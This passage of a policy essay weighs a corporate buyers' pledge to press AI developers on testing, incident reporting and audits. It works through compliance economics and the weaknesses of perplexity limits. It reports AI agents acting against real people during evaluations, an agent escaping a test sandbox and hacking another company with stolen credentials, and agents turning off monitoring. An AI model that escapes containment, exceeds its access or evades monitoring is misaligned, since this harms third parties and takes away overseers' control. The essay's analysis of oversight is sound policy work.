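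The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, already tests leading models before release. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A pledge that relied only on the institute would have had no new results from those tests during the pause, so signatories should accept several evaluators. Because testing can itself cause harm, they should also set security rules for their tests. They could pay for the tests through a common fund, so that evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for their fees.

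The incident clause would fill a larger gap in the law. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agent had escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state said the hack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people, or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

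Customers might never hear about even an incident that developers must report. In California, the reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from the public records law. From 2027, the office will publish only a yearly summary without names. EU rules require developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. A bank that gives AI agents access to its systems would want to know about a hack like this one, but for now it depends on the developer choosing to announce it.

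If signatories left whenever a developer reported an incident, developers would stop reporting. A prompt report should instead lead to questions and a public record of what the developer fixed, as in the better palm oil grievance systems. Signatories should move their spending only if the developer hid the incident or failed to fix the problem. Employees may be the best source of evidence that a developer hid an incident. SB 53 protects safety staff who go to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers, but it doesn't mention customers. The pledge could require developers to let staff contact the checking body too.

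### When complying pays

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, of which signatories provide 8%, or $1.6 billion. If it fails the pledge's conditions, they move half of that spending elsewhere. The developer is short of computing capacity, so it sells half of the capacity they free up to customers it would otherwise have turned away. It loses 60 cents of profit on each dollar of sales it can't replace.

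lost profit = $20 billion × 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = $240 million

If compliance costs $200 million a year, complying leaves the developer $40 million better off. In general:

break-even share = compliance cost / (revenue × share moved × share not replaced × profit per dollar)

Here that is $200 million divided by $3 billion, or 6.7%. The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

| What changes in the example | Share of revenue signatories must provide |
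|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% |
| Signatories move all their spending | 3.3% |
| Signatories move only a fifth | 17% |
| The developer replaces 90% of the lost sales | 33% |
| Testing also delays a release, losing $1 billion in sales | 27% |
| The law already requires three quarters of the work | 1.7% |

Large banks buy roughly 7% of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, so they could just about make compliance worthwhile for a developer in the basic example. They couldn't if the developer had a long queue of customers or expected a costly delay. A fast-growing developer's revenue may soon pass its old level after the signatories leave, but it would still earn less than if they had stayed, unless it lacked the capacity to serve everyone.

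The delay affects the result much more than the price of the tests does. The clause would be considerably cheaper to accept if evaluators could work during the last weeks of development instead of starting when the model is finished. The last row shows why a pledge close to the law is easier to win but changes less. A small coalition could secure compliance at an extra cost of $50 million, but developers would have done most of the required work anyway.

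### Models that signatories never buy

A developer could sell a carefully tested model to signatories and a riskier one to everyone else. Different customers already get different versions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). There can be good reasons for this, such as giving security researchers a less restricted model so they can find flaws before criminals do.

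The clause on every model therefore requires the same testing and reporting for all versions, but not identical safeguards, following the soy moratorium's whole-farm rule. It does not ban military uses, because a ban could bring signatories with defence contracts into conflict with the Defense Department. Government work might still be a loophole, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and a developer would probably insist on the same exception in the pledge.

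Other dangers arise before anyone buys a model. The Hugging Face hack began in a test environment. According to Boone, OpenAI also reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A signatory that checks only the products on sale would miss both problems.

This objection doesn't rule out a pledge. Soy farmers also cleared forest long before they had a crop to sell, and the traders' threat worked because the farmers would want buyers later. But the clearing was visible in satellite images, and there is no comparable public record of which models a developer trains or how its staff use them.

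*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes disclosures that could provide part of such a record. Developers would regularly report how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. An auditor could use these records to look for large training runs or internal projects that the developer hadn't declared. The records wouldn't show whether the work was safe, and a small project could be dangerous. Until developers accept such audits, signatories can do little with this clause beyond publishing a list of what developers refuse to disclose.

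### Tests that become less reliable

Signatories might prefer a number to all this judgement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested one possible measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next:

loss = −average of ln(*p*), and perplexity = e^loss

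A model that gives every correct fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A pledge could in principle adopt the same limits.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argues that perplexity alone would be a poor basis for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to his figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general capability, and its o3 model scored 149. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker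 model first.

Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its model's loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately crude example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A limit could also cause leakage within a single company by pushing it to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

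Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, provided that a competent third party enforces it. They expect people to notice the worst gaming, and the standard could then improve. RE100 has closed loopholes similarly. But its loopholes mostly led to misleading claims about electricity, while a developer that gamed a safety limit might cause serious harm before anyone closed the loophole. The pledge should therefore use several measures, treat no single number as a pass, and let evaluators look for deliberate evasion.

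A pass may also mean less over time. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. An evaluator might find nothing wrong with a new model either because it behaves well or because the evaluator can no longer detect bad behavior. Developers could then comply fully with the pledge while signatories learned less from the evaluations each year.

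Monitors could get worse at detecting bad behaviour by AI models, a problem forest pledges didn't have with satellite detection of clearing. Evaluators should have to publish how confident they are that they would have caught bad behaviour. They could estimate this by planting problems and testing whether their monitors detect them. If that confidence falls too low, the body should withhold a pass even without evidence of harm. Developers would reasonably object that they couldn't prove a negative, but without this rule the least transparent models would have an advantage.

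### Whether a pledge would distract from law

The best argument for trying is that buyers can act now on gaps in the law. A company could ask for incident reports at its next contract renewal, without waiting for a legislature to lower SB 53's threshold. Contract terms might also outlast state laws, since a federal law could override SB 53 without affecting developers' contracts with their customers.

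Buyers may not get the terms they ask for. One bank has little influence over a developer with customers waiting, and a coalition large enough to matter could take years to form. Incident reports and notice of changes should be easier to get, because they are little burden to a developer with nothing to hide. The first large customer to secure these terms would also give others wording to copy.

The best argument against a pledge is that it could take attention from laws that would do much more. A law can cover consumers and companies that don't sign, and it can apply directly to testing and internal use. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over how it developed and tested its models (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026) and wants a court to order changes. A dissatisfied customer can only stop buying. Legislators are also making progress.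 Illinois modelled its AI law on those of California and New York as part of a push for common state rules in the absence of federal ones (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Developers could cite a voluntary pledge as a reason not to pass more laws.

The earlier cases don't settle whether this would happen. The EU passed its deforestation regulation after hundreds of companies had made commitments, so pledges didn't prevent that law, though lawmakers might have acted sooner or more strictly without them. In Mato Grosso, legislators responded to the moratorium by passing a law against it. Larsen and colleagues consider a similar worry about perplexity limits and judge, without measuring either effect, that the benefits of creating a real standard most likely outweigh the risk of crowding out better ones.

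The drafters could reduce the risk by copying RE100's rule on lobbying. Signatories and listed developers would promise not to cite the pledge as a reason to oppose safety laws, and each clause would expire once the law imposed an equivalent duty on every developer. Negotiating all six clauses would still take years of effort that campaigners could spend on legislation, and the clause covering every model might be unenforceable without government powers. Requests for incident reports and notice of changes would take much less effort away from legislation, because companies can include them in negotiations they already have to conduct.
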